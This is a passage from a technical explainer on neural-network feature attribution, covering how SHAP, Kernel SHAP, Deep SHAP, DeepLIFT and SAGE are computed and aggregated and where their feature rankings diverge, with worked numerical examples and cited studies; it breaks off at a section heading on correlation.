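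The calculations are correct, but whether they reveal a flaw depends on what the reader expects from SHAP. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and the average includes inputs with x1 = 0, where X2 matters a great deal, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva ask which features guarantee the prediction. X1 gets a score of zero because its effects cancel out, but many users would probably take the score to mean that X1 has no effect. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

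Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function. In their main version, v(S) is 1 if the known values guarantee the same prediction, or one within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. With this value function, X1 gets a score of 1 in the example and X2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in their sense. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares this approach to measuring voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

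The new scores lose information that SHAP provides. They add up to 1, not to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and they are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They are also less suited to networks with continuous outputs. For 2·x1 + 1.5·x2, only x1 and x2 together guarantee the prediction, so each gets ½ for every input, and each would still get ½ if the weights were 100 and 0.01.

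A milder version defines v(S) as the probability that the prediction stays the same. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, while the new version never did. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so this count doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. The new version also doesn't guarantee that irrelevant features score zero.

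For complex models such as neural networks, checking whether some features guarantee a prediction takes too much computation, so the team's software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. In 2026 the team compared its rankings with SHAP's on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasizes the top few features. The overlap was 0.06 or less for all 20 images. The team concludes that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many studies that rely on SHAP. The comparison shows that the two methods rank pixels very differently, but without an independent measure of which pixels matter, it can't show that SHAP's ranking is wrong.

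## How SHAP values are computed for a neural network

Computing exact SHAP values requires evaluating the value function for every subset of the features. With 20 features there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, subsets, and each further feature doubles the number. Marginal SHAP also averages the prediction for each subset over the background data, so with 20 features and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 105 million runs of the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the limit for exact calculation at 20 to 25 features.

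Software therefore estimates SHAP values. Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP need only the model's predictions, so they work for any model. Deep SHAP also uses the network's layers, which makes it much faster but usually less accurate.

A one-unit network is small enough to compare all three with the exact answer:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3)

The input is x1 = 18, x2 = 6 and x3 = 12, and unknown features take a reference value of zero.

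| Known features | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| X1 | 18 |
| X2 | 6 |
| X3 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 24 |
| X1 and X3 | 6 |
| X2 and X3 | 0 |
| All three | 12 |

The Shapley formula gives 14 for X1, 5 for X2 and −7 for X3.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling applies the definition of the Shapley value to a random selection of orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with every feature unknown.
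3. Set the features to their actual values one at a time, in that order, and record how much each one changes the prediction.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each feature.

In the order X3, X1, X2, the prediction starts at 0 and goes to 0, 6 and then 12, so the changes are 0 for X3, 6 for X1 and 6 for X2. In the reverse order, it starts at 0 and goes to 6, 24 and then 12, so the changes are 6 for X2, 18 for X1 and −12 for X3. The averages over the two orders are 12 for X1, 6 for X2 and −6 for X3. They add up to the prediction of 12, as the changes in any order do, but they aren't yet the exact SHAP values.

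With 20 features, each order needs 19 new subsets, since all orders share the empty and the full set. A hundred orders need about 1,900 subsets instead of about a million. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

A simple way to reduce the error is to follow each order with its reverse. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on such paired samples, shows that a single pair gives the exact answer if features interact at most two at a time. When two features interact, the one that joins second gets the whole effect of the interaction, and reversing the order gives it to the other, so each gets half on average. In the example, all three features interact, with a joint effect of 6 beyond what pairs of features explain. The exact values give each feature 2 of this effect. The pair of orders gives 3 to X2, 3 to X3 and nothing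 to X1, which is in the middle both times, and this difference accounts for the whole error.

Some versions estimate each feature's SHAP value separately. In a survey of 24 algorithms, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note that this takes twice as many evaluations and no longer guarantees completeness. However, it lets the analyst use more samples for the features whose effects vary most across subsets.

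### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which obtains all the scores at once from a linear regression. The regression looks for scores φ1, …, φp such that, for each subset S, the sum of the scores of the features in S comes close to v(S) − v(∅). Its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if it includes every subset and weights the squared error for each by the Shapley kernel:

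π(S) = (p − 1) / [ C(p, |S|) · |S| · (p − |S|) ]

Here C(p, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The table shows the weights for ten features.

| Known features in the subset | Number of subsets | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1 | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

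The 20 subsets with exactly one known or one unknown feature make up 2% of the total but receive 39% of the weight. A subset with one known feature shows what that feature does alone, and a subset with one unknown feature shows what that feature adds to all the others. Medium-sized subsets mix the effects of many features. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full sets, which makes their weights infinite. The regression therefore treats them as constraints, which guarantees completeness.

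In practice Kernel SHAP uses a sample of subsets:

1. Draw a subset size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(p − s)), as *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes, and then a random subset of that size.
2. Calculate v(S).
3. Record the subset as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each known feature.
4. After enough draws, fit the regression under the completeness constraint. The draws already follow the kernel, so each row counts equally.

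In the three-feature example, all six subsets between the empty and the full set have the same weight. The regression on all six gives the correct SHAP values of 14, 5 and −7, although sums of these scores differ from the six predictions by between 1 and 7. A poor fit doesn't make the coefficients wrong when every subset is included, but it matters when only a sample is used. If the value function is a sum of separate effects, Kernel SHAP is exact once the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the coefficients. The further the function is from such a sum, the more the result depends on which subsets are in the sample.

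Kernel SHAP can sample each subset together with its complement, which reduces the error, as reversing the order does in permutation sampling. It can also apply a penalty that pulls small coefficients toward zero. This penalty reduces noise but introduces a systematic error, so two analysts who both report "Kernel SHAP" may have used estimators with different biases.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with background data:

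1. Take one row of the background data as the reference input.
2. Run the network on that row and on the actual input.
3. Pass multipliers backward through the layers, as DeepLIFT does, to get an attribution for each feature.
4. Repeat for every background row and average the attributions.

Averaging over rows is correct because marginal SHAP's value function is an average over background rows. By additivity, its Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values computed with each row as a fixed reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee proved this in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) to correct the original Deep SHAP of 2017, which used a single reference made of feature averages. For example, suppose the network is ReLU(x), the input is 4, and the two background rows are −4 and 4. The rows average to 0, so the original version gives x an attribution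 of 4 − 0 = 4. With each row as a separate reference, x gets 4 and 0, which average to 2. The correct attribution is 2, because the prediction for the input is 4 and the average prediction for the background rows is 2.

The backward pass can also use exact Shapley values for individual parts of the network. For a unit that returns the largest of its n inputs, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm whose number of steps grows with n² instead of n·2^n.

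### When DeepLIFT gives a Shapley value

Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. The two are equal for a linear network with the same reference input, because each feature then adds its weight times its difference from the reference, regardless of the order in which features are added. If the reference is the average background row, the result is also the marginal SHAP value. If the features are also independent, it equals the conditional SHAP value too. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form, so their link between DeepLIFT and SHAP relies on both linearity and independence.

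A nonlinear network can meet the condition too, if it processes each feature separately and only adds up the results at the end. No features interact in such a network, so completeness leaves only one possible score for each. Most networks combine features before applying a curve, and then the equality generally fails, as it does in the three-feature example:

| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
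| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 18 | 6 | −12 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 13.5 | 4.5 | −6 |
| Exact Shapley values | 14 | 5 | −7 |

Rescale compares only the two endpoints. The input and the output of the ReLU both rise from 0 to 12, so the multiplier is 1, as if there were no threshold. But X3 has no effect when it is added first, because the output is already 0 and can't go lower. RevealCancel partly accounts for this, but it moves X1 and X2 together as one positive group, so it misses the orders in which X3 comes between them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) treats the two rules as members of one family. Rescale puts a unit's inputs in one group and RevealCancel puts them in two. More groups would come closer to the exact values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

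Combining layers adds another error, because the chain rule that DeepLIFT uses doesn't hold for Shapley values in general. The two networks in the section on DeepLIFT compute the same function, so they have the same Shapley values, 2.5 and −0.5. The Rescale rule gives these values only for the network with one ReLU.

### Predictions for unlikely inputs

Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP can use any value function, including a conditional one. Analysts usually run them in marginal form because it is the easiest to calculate. Sarpong and Commey describe this form as Kernel SHAP's default. For each subset, the software copies the known values into every background row, runs the network on the altered rows, and averages the predictions. This doesn't require information about how the features are related.

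As with permutation, the altered rows can be impossible, such as one that combines a weight of 50 kilograms with a body mass index of 40. Deep SHAP runs the network only on the actual input and unaltered background rows, but its results are still affected by this problem because the marginal values it approximates depend on the altered rows.

Conditional estimators avoid these rows by estimating what the unknown features are likely to be. Averaging over background rows that match the known values exactly works poorly, as the diabetes example in the previous section showed. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues compare several alternatives:

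- The analyst can accept rows with similar values, but matches are still scarce when many features are known.
- A normal distribution fitted to the data gives the conditional distribution from a formula. The result can be badly wrong if the data don't follow that distribution.
- A generative model can learn to produce realistic values for any set of unknown features. The network then has to run on many generated rows for each subset.
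- A surrogate model is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's predictions when some features are hidden. It needs only one run per subset.

Chen and colleagues consider the last two the most promising and cite work in which the surrogate was more accurate. Both require training another model, and that model's errors affect the SHAP values. These errors are hard to measure because the true conditional averages are known only for artificial data.

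### How large the errors are

In 2019, Ancona and colleagues compared DeepLIFT directly with Shapley values on three neural networks. The first predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values for 100 patients, with 262,144 network runs per patient. The second classified DNA sequences like those in the 2017 tests of DeepLIFT, and the third classified handwritten digits of 784 pixels. For these two, they estimated Shapley values with permutation-style sampling until the results settled, which took about 45 minutes for the DNA and four hours for the digits. All the methods used a reference of zero, so the results for DeepLIFT with Rescale also apply to Deep SHAP in that setting.

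DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and setting one feature at a time to zero all gave rougher approximations than the team's own method, DASP, both in the size of the scores and in their ranking. For each feature, DASP considers random subsets of a given size, assumes the total input to each unit follows a bell curve, and tracks the curve's mean and variance through the layers. It needs at most on the order of p² network runs. Sampling eventually became more accurate, but only after many more runs. On the DNA task, the combination of Rescale and RevealCancel that DeepLIFT's developers recommend came closest among the methods that work backward from the output. On the digits, Kernel SHAP did worse than simple sampling, perhaps because the network was far from linear.

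That last result contrasts with Lundberg and Lee's experiments, in which Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling. The number of features may partly explain the difference. In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested estimators on boosted trees and found that Kernel SHAP with complementary subsets approached the exact values fastest for datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, adaptive methods, which concentrate their samples on the most variable features, did better. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset slowed the estimators, but it slowed the adaptive methods least.

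Newer estimators have reduced the error considerably. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces Kernel SHAP's linear regression with boosted trees. Its method, Tree MSR, samples subsets, trains the trees to predict v(S) from the list of known features, and calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly, which is fast for trees. It then uses the sampled subsets to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' prediction errors, and adds these estimates as a correction. The correction becomes smaller and less noisy as the trees fit better.

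Across eight datasets, Tree MSR's error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's, and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Leverage SHAP is a version of Kernel SHAP that chooses its subsets according to how strongly they can influence the regression. Tree MSR needs enough samples to train its trees, and with few samples it did worse than Kernel SHAP.

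Theoretical results now also give a rough idea of how many subsets are enough. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) separates the error into a main term, which follows the usual large-sample formula, and a remainder. If the value function is bounded and the main term is of the usual size, a number of subsets proportional to p·(log p)⁴ is enough to control the remainder for Kernel SHAP, and p·(log p)² for Leverage SHAP. Both grow far more slowly than 2^p. The bounds don't specify the constants, so an analyst can't use them to determine whether 2,000 subsets are enough for a particular network.

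All these errors measure how far an estimate is from the Shapley values of a chosen value function. A better estimator can approximate the marginal SHAP values more closely, for example, but it doesn't make those values more suitable for answering the analyst's question.

### How sampling can change a ranking

Small errors matter most when features have similar attributions. Suppose that, after 100 random orders, two features have attributions of 0.50 and 0.45, each with a standard error of 0.10. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.14, so the ranking is little better than a guess. Reducing that standard error to half the difference would take about 3,200 orders. Some software stops sampling once the errors fall below a fixed limit, but Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking may still be uncertain. They suggest continuing until further samples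 are very unlikely to change it.

Deep SHAP has no such noise for a given set of background rows, but the rows are usually a random sample. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters for a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random background samples of each size they tested, used each sample to calculate SHAP values for 13,476 admissions, and ranked the features by the total size of their values. They then split each ranking into four groups, from most to least important, and compared the rankings with two scores. One measures how much the groups' features overlap between rankings, and the other measures how far neighboring features stay in the same order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

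| Background rows | Same features in each group | Same order of neighbors | Same order, second group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 | 0.269 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 | 0.387 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 | 0.476 |

SHAP's documentation suggested 100 rows at the time. With that number, the broad groups were fairly stable but the exact order was not, and the order remained unstable even with 1,000 rows. The top and bottom groups were more stable than the two in the middle. An analyst could therefore report with some confidence that a feature is among the most important, but not that it ranks seventh rather than eighth. The study covers one network and one dataset, so other networks and datasets may need a different number of rows.

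A larger sample removes noise, but the ranking also depends on which population the sample comes from, just as it depends on the reference input in DeepLIFT. In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues used Deep SHAP to explain a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When they compared him with 1,000 people from the general population, his age and sex were among the main reasons for his predicted risk. When they compared him with 1,000 men over 60, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

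### Running costs

The table shows approximately how much computation it takes to explain one prediction with p = 20 features and B = 100 background rows. The numbers of orders and subsets are examples.

| Method | Network runs | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact marginal SHAP | 2^p × B | 105 million |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | 100 × (p − 1) × B | 190,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 subsets | 2,000 × B | 200,000 |
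| Deep SHAP | B, each with a backward pass | 100 |

Every method's computing time rises in proportion to the number of background rows, so using a larger sample to stabilize a ranking takes longer. Permutation sampling can reduce the time by drawing one background row for each order instead of using them all, but the estimate from each order is then noisier. In this example, explaining 10,000 predictions would take two billion network runs with Kernel SHAP and one million with Deep SHAP.

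The gap in measured running time is smaller but still large. Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper explains a model that recognizes handwritten zeros, in which a neural network passes its output to boosted trees. Deep SHAP was about ten times faster than methods that use only predictions, of which Kernel SHAP was the fastest. Erasing the pixels that Deep SHAP ranked highest changed the prediction about as much as erasing those ranked highest by a sampling method that estimates each feature separately, and more than erasing those ranked highest by Kernel SHAP.

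Analysts who need many explanations of the same network can also do most of the computation in advance. FastSHAP trains a second network to output SHAP values directly, so each new explanation takes a single run of that second network. The training requires a lot of computation, and according to the 2022 survey, the resulting values are imperfect and differ from one training run to the next. For images and text, treating patches of pixels or whole sentences as single features reduces the computation most methods need, but the scores then describe the groups and not the features within them.

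## From scores for single predictions to a ranking of features

DeepLIFT and SHAP return one attribution per feature for every input, so explaining 10,000 predictions from 20 features produces 200,000 numbers. To rank the features, the analyst has to combine each feature's 10,000 attributions into a single score. Drop-column loss doesn't need this step because it is already an average over the test rows.

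### Three ways to average

The simplest rule is to average each feature's signed attributions, but positive and negative values cancel. For any one input, the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Over the whole dataset these differences average zero, so the features' signed means add up to zero. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) therefore warns that averaging SHAP values without first taking absolute values divides a total of zero among the features. With DeepLIFT, the signed means add up to the average prediction minus the reference prediction. These means can show why a group's predictions differ from the reference prediction, but a feature with large effects in both directions can still have a signed mean of zero.

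The two most common rules for combining a feature's scores across inputs are the mean absolute value and the mean square, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026). These can rank features differently. Suppose feature A contributes 10 to the prediction for 1% of inputs and nothing for the rest, while feature B contributes +0.5 for half of the inputs and −0.5 for the other half. The mean absolute value ranks B higher (0.5 against 0.1), while the mean square ranks A higher (1 against 0.25).

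| Rule | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean square | 1.0 | 0.25 |

These numbers fit DeepLIFT with a reference input in which A has its usual value. SHAP compares each prediction with the average prediction, so if the two features don't interact, A would score 9.9 for the rare inputs and −0.1 for the others. The mean absolute value of A's scores would be about 0.2 and their mean square 0.99, so both rankings would stay the same.

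The mean absolute value shows how far a feature typically moves a prediction. An analyst who worries about rare but large effects, such as a drug interaction that endangers a few patients, is better off with the mean square, although it varies more from sample to sample. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 10 of the rare ones, give or take 3, so A's mean square could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3.

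Whitehouse and colleagues derive confidence intervals for both rules. They estimate the average for the best possible prediction function, not for one trained network. Averaging a network's own SHAP values gives a biased estimate of this target, and the usual interval would be valid only if the network learned at an unattainably fast rate. They therefore add correction terms for the errors in the network and in the estimated SHAP values. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so they replace the kink with a smooth curve. The method assumes that mixing values from different rows doesn't create impossible inputs, so it doesn't cover a table with duplicate columns.

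### When a score of zero is misleading

Analysts often discard features with a low mean absolute SHAP value. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that even a score of exactly zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the feature. A small case shows how this can happen with marginal SHAP. Two columns are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and a network makes these predictions:

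| x1 | x2 | Prediction | Occurs in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

For both real rows, x1 raises the expected prediction by 0.5 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.5 if it joins second. Its SHAP value is therefore 0 for both rows, although the network's output depends on x1 when x2 = 1. In this example, x2 alone still determines the prediction for every real row. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a stronger case, with data on a ring, in which a feature also affects the predictions for real rows but still scores zero on all of them.

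To fix this, they shuffle every column separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the explained rows include combinations such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. In the small case, this raises x1's score from 0 to 0.25. They prove that a small score on the shuffled data does mean the feature has little effect on the model's output, even when the score is a Kernel SHAP estimate. The guarantee applies only to the model, and a feature the model ignores may still carry information about the outcome.

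### Explaining predictions and explaining accuracy

Neither averaging rule uses the true outcomes. As Ewald and colleagues note, SHAP summaries depend only on the prediction function. Scrambling the outcomes in the test set would change the drop-column losses but leave every SHAP value the same. A large attribution therefore means that a feature moves the prediction a lot, whether toward the true outcome or away from it. For example, when a borrower's income raises the predicted chance of default, the prediction gets better if the borrower defaults and worse if not.

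An overfitted network shows the consequence for a ranking. Suppose the outcome is 2·x1 plus noise, and x9 is an unrelated column. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. By chance, x9 matched some of the noise in the training data, so the network learned

f(x) = 2·x1 + 0.5·x9.

With a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT and SHAP both give x9 an attribution of 0.5·x9. The average absolute value of such a normal variable is about 0.8, so the mean absolute scores are 1.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x9. x9 accounts for a fifth of the total and would rank above any useful feature with a weight below 0.5. But the term 0.5·x9 only adds error to predictions for new data, and its average square is 0.25. If the analyst deletes x9 and the retrained network learns 2·x1, the squared test error falls by that amount, so the drop-column loss is −0.25.

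### SAGE: Shapley values for the loss

It is possible to keep Shapley's averaging and still measure accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. Its value function is the fall in expected loss when the network knows the features in S, compared with always predicting the average:

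v(S) = E[ℓ(f∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(fS(XS), Y)]

Here ℓ is the loss function, fS(XS) is the network's average prediction when only the features in S are known, and f∅ is its average prediction when none are. The SAGE value of a feature is its Shapley value for this function. The values add up to the network's total reduction in loss, and a feature that makes predictions worse can have a negative value.

In the overfitted example, learning x9 first changes the prediction from 0 to 0.5·x9, which raises the squared error by 0.25. Learning it after x1 changes the prediction from 2·x1 to 2·x1 + 0.5·x9, which also raises the error by 0.25. The SAGE value of x9 on test data is therefore −0.25, and the value of x1 is 4. They sum to 3.75, which is how much lower the network's squared error is than that of predicting the average.

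SAGE also equals the average of the Shapley values for each row's loss, so an analyst could compute it row by row. Covert and colleagues instead add the features in a random order for each sampled row and record how much each feature lowers the loss. This took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than the row-by-row calculation. The sampling stops once the largest standard error is a small fraction of the spread of the scores, such as 1%.

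SAGE is defined with conditional averages but computed with marginal ones in practice, and the two versions can differ when features are correlated. Like drop-column loss, SAGE depends on the network's accuracy, which is why Paillard and colleagues got better estimates from ensembles.

Because SAGE uses outcomes, it can also detect faulty data. Covert and colleagues trained a model on a bank's marketing records, then added one to the month in every row of a test set. The month's SAGE value fell far below what it was on correct data. Mean absolute SHAP values couldn't show that the month was now moving predictions in the wrong direction, because they measure only how strongly it moves them.

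### A feature with 72% of the credit and no measurable benefit

On real data, how much a feature affects a model's predictions can differ greatly from how much it affects the model's accuracy. In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) trained twelve kinds of model to predict which of 199 mutated protein fragments from tumors provoke an immune response. The seven features included the gene that the fragment came from and the HLA type, which is the variant of the molecule that displays the fragment to immune cells.

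In the neural network, the gene received 71.8% of the total mean absolute SHAP value and the HLA type 13.0%. González then removed features, retrained, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Guessing gives 0.5. Without the gene, the network's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.709 to 0.724. When he removed the HLA type as well, balanced accuracy fell to 0.521.

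The dataset has 173 genes for 199 fragments, so the network learned the weight for a typical gene from a single fragment. To test whether this explained the high score, González shuffled the categorical columns among the fragments, retrained the network, and computed the SHAP values again. The shuffled gene column received almost exactly the same share as the real one. SHAP correctly measured how strongly the network responded to the gene, but this response was mostly memorization.

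The retraining results don't prove that the gene carries no information. The accuracy of the best model, a linear one, dropped from 0.760 to 0.713 without the gene. But its accuracy also varied by about 0.1 between the five test portions of the data, so the dataset is too small to show whether the drop was real.

### Training data or test data

González computed the SHAP values on the same 199 fragments he used to fit the models. Most genes in new fragments would have been absent from the training data, and the network would have had no weight for them, so the gene's share would probably have been smaller.

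*OTCliM* (2024), a study on predicting atmospheric turbulence from weather data, deliberately used training rows. The paper's reason is that SHAP explains predictions rather than true values, and predictions are usually closer to the true values on training data. But some of that closeness may come from overfitting. In the example above, x9 brings the training predictions closer to the true values because the network has fitted noise.

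Using test data doesn't solve this problem for SHAP either. The network applies the same weight to x9 on training and test data, so the mean absolute attribution of x9 is about 0.4 on both. For SAGE, however, the choice of data can reverse the sign. If a weight of 0.5 minimizes the training error, x9 lowers the squared error on the training data by 0.25, which makes its SAGE value +0.25 there, compared with −0.25 on test data. Covert and colleagues calculated their SAGE values on test data.

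### Which output the scores explain

The ranking of a classifier's features can also depend on whether the analyst explains the probability or the logit. Suppose half of the customers have a logit of 0 before feature A raises or lowers it by 1. The other half have a logit of 6 before feature B raises or lowers it by 2. If the attributions equal these changes, the mean absolute scores for the logit are 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

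On the probability scale, A moves a 50% chance up to 73% or down to 27%. B starts from a chance of 99.8% and changes it by less than two percentage points. The mean absolute scores are now about 0.12 for A and less than 0.01 for B. A feature that changes the odds can rank high on the logit scale even if the customers it affects have an almost certain outcome, whereas features that matter in uncertain cases rank higher on the probability scale. With more than two classes, the analyst also has to choose which class to explain or how to combine the classes.

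### One category in several columns

One-hot encoding, the usual way to give a network a category such as color, uses one column per color, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. The analyst then has to combine the columns' attributions to get a score for color.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose red adds 2 to a prediction and blue adds 2.5. If the reference is red and the actual item is blue, the red column gets −2 and the blue column gets +2.5. Their sum is 0.5, the true effect of the change in color. Taking absolute values before adding gives 4.5, which would rank color far too high.

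When features interact, even the signed sum can be wrong for Shapley values. Consider the network

f = ReLU(x + blue − red − 1),

with x = 1 and a blue item, compared with a reference of x = 0 and a red item. The prediction is 1 and the reference prediction is 0. The output stays at 0 until x, blue and red have all changed, so each column gets 1/3 and color gets 2/3 in total. If both color columns change together as one feature, x and color are equally necessary and each gets 1/2. Encoding color in two columns has doubled its score relative to x. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives each column 1/3.

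Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that treating the columns as one group gives the Shapley value of the original category, while summing the columns' separate Shapley values generally doesn't. In their simulated example, the sum often had the wrong sign. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls summing "a common misconception" and recommends the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which a group's columns join consecutively. In the color example, each column's Owen value is 1/4, and they add up to the correct 1/2. González avoided the problem by having SHAP hide the whole gene column at once, so the gene's high score didn't come from adding up 173 columns.

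A feature's measured importance also depends on how its categories are defined. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) merged the categories of a race feature, for example into White and all others, and trained a new classifier each time. The average SHAP value of race fell in every case, and other features gained importance. Someone could merge categories to make a model look less discriminatory, although part of the change may reflect real differences between the retrained models.

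### What a published ranking must state

With so many choices, a list of features labeled "SHAP importance" isn't enough for someone else to reproduce it. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use additive attributions:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | How the model was built, and whether the scores explain a logit, a probability or another number |
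| 2. Features and display | What counts as one feature, how columns are grouped, and whether scores are signed, absolute or rescaled |
| 3. Reference | The reference input or background data |
| 4. Absence | The value function, such as marginal or conditional |
| 5. Sampling design | How the method chooses orders or subsets of features |
| 6. Properties | Which axioms, such as completeness, the method satisfies |
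| 7. Approximation | The number of samples, the random seeds and the estimated error |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the model has random weights or learns from shuffled outcomes |
| 9. Evaluation | At least one measure of how well the scores reflect the model, and one of how stable they are |
| 10. Known problems | Which weaknesses apply, such as correlated features |

The checklist is a proposal rather than an accepted standard, and it mainly covers explanations of single predictions. A description of a ranking also needs to state the averaging rule, the number of rows, and whether they came from the training or test data. For SAGE and drop-column loss, it also needs to state the loss function. An adequate description might be "mean absolute marginal SHAP values of the logit for 2,000 test rows, estimated by Kernel SHAP with 2,000 subsets and 500 background rows from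 the training data, with one-hot columns grouped, for five networks with different seeds."

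## When the rankings agree and when they diverge

Drop-column loss, DeepLIFT and SHAP rank features in the same order when the features are independent and the network is linear and well trained. With real data, at least one of these conditions usually fails, and each failure changes the rankings predictably.

### The case in which all methods agree

Suppose the features are independent and the network has learned the true relationship exactly:

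f(x) = b + β1·x1 + … + βp·xp

Let σj be the standard deviation of feature j. The other features give no information about its value, so a network retrained without it loses the whole βj·xj term, and the drop-column loss is βj²·σj². DeepLIFT with a mean reference and both versions of SHAP all give feature j an attribution of βj times the difference between xj and its average, as explained in the section on computing SHAP values. The mean square of these attributions is also βj²·σj², which is the feature's SAGE value. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) uses this result as the known answer in a simulation, where coefficients of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 on independent features with a variance of 1 give importances of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

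The mean absolute attribution is c·|βj|·σj, where c depends on the shape of the feature's distribution. The value of c is about 0.80 for a normal distribution, 0.87 for a uniform one and 1 for a fair coin toss. If all the features have the same shape, every method ranks them by |βj|·σj, the size of the coefficient times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is needed because the coefficient depends on the feature's unit. Recording age in months instead of years divides its coefficient by 12 and multiplies its standard deviation by 12, so the product stays the same.

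The rankings can differ just because the features' contributions have differently shaped distributions. In the previous section, feature A added 10 to the prediction for 1% of inputs, and feature B added or subtracted 0.5. If A and B are independent, their drop-column losses are 0.99 and 0.25. Ranking them by mean squared SHAP value gives the same order, but ranking them by mean absolute SHAP value reverses it. Someone who wants to compare SHAP with drop-column loss should therefore square the SHAP values before averaging them.

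The reference input can also change the order. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use the example

Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise,

in which X1 and X2 have the same coefficient and the same spread, but X1 is centered on 0 and X2 on 2. Their drop-column losses are equal. With a reference of zeros, however, DeepLIFT gives X2 a mean absolute attribution of about 2.0 and X1 one of 0.8, because a typical value of X2 is far from zero. With the averages as the reference, both get 0.8.

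The agreement extends to curved effects as long as the network computes a separate effect gj(xj) for each feature and adds them up. Drop-column loss, the mean square of the SHAP values and SAGE then all equal the variance of gj(xj). *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* describes such additive relationships with independent features as one of the very few cases in which these measures coincide. DeepLIFT with a mean reference generally gives a different result, because the effect of a feature's average value generally differs from its average effect. For x², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, SHAP compares each effect with the average effect, which is 1, while DeepLIFT compares it with the effect at x = 0, which is 0. The mean square is therefore 2 for SHAP and 3 for DeepLIFT. Averaging DeepLIFT over real rows as references, as Deep SHAP does, removes this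 difference.

### How correlation changes the order

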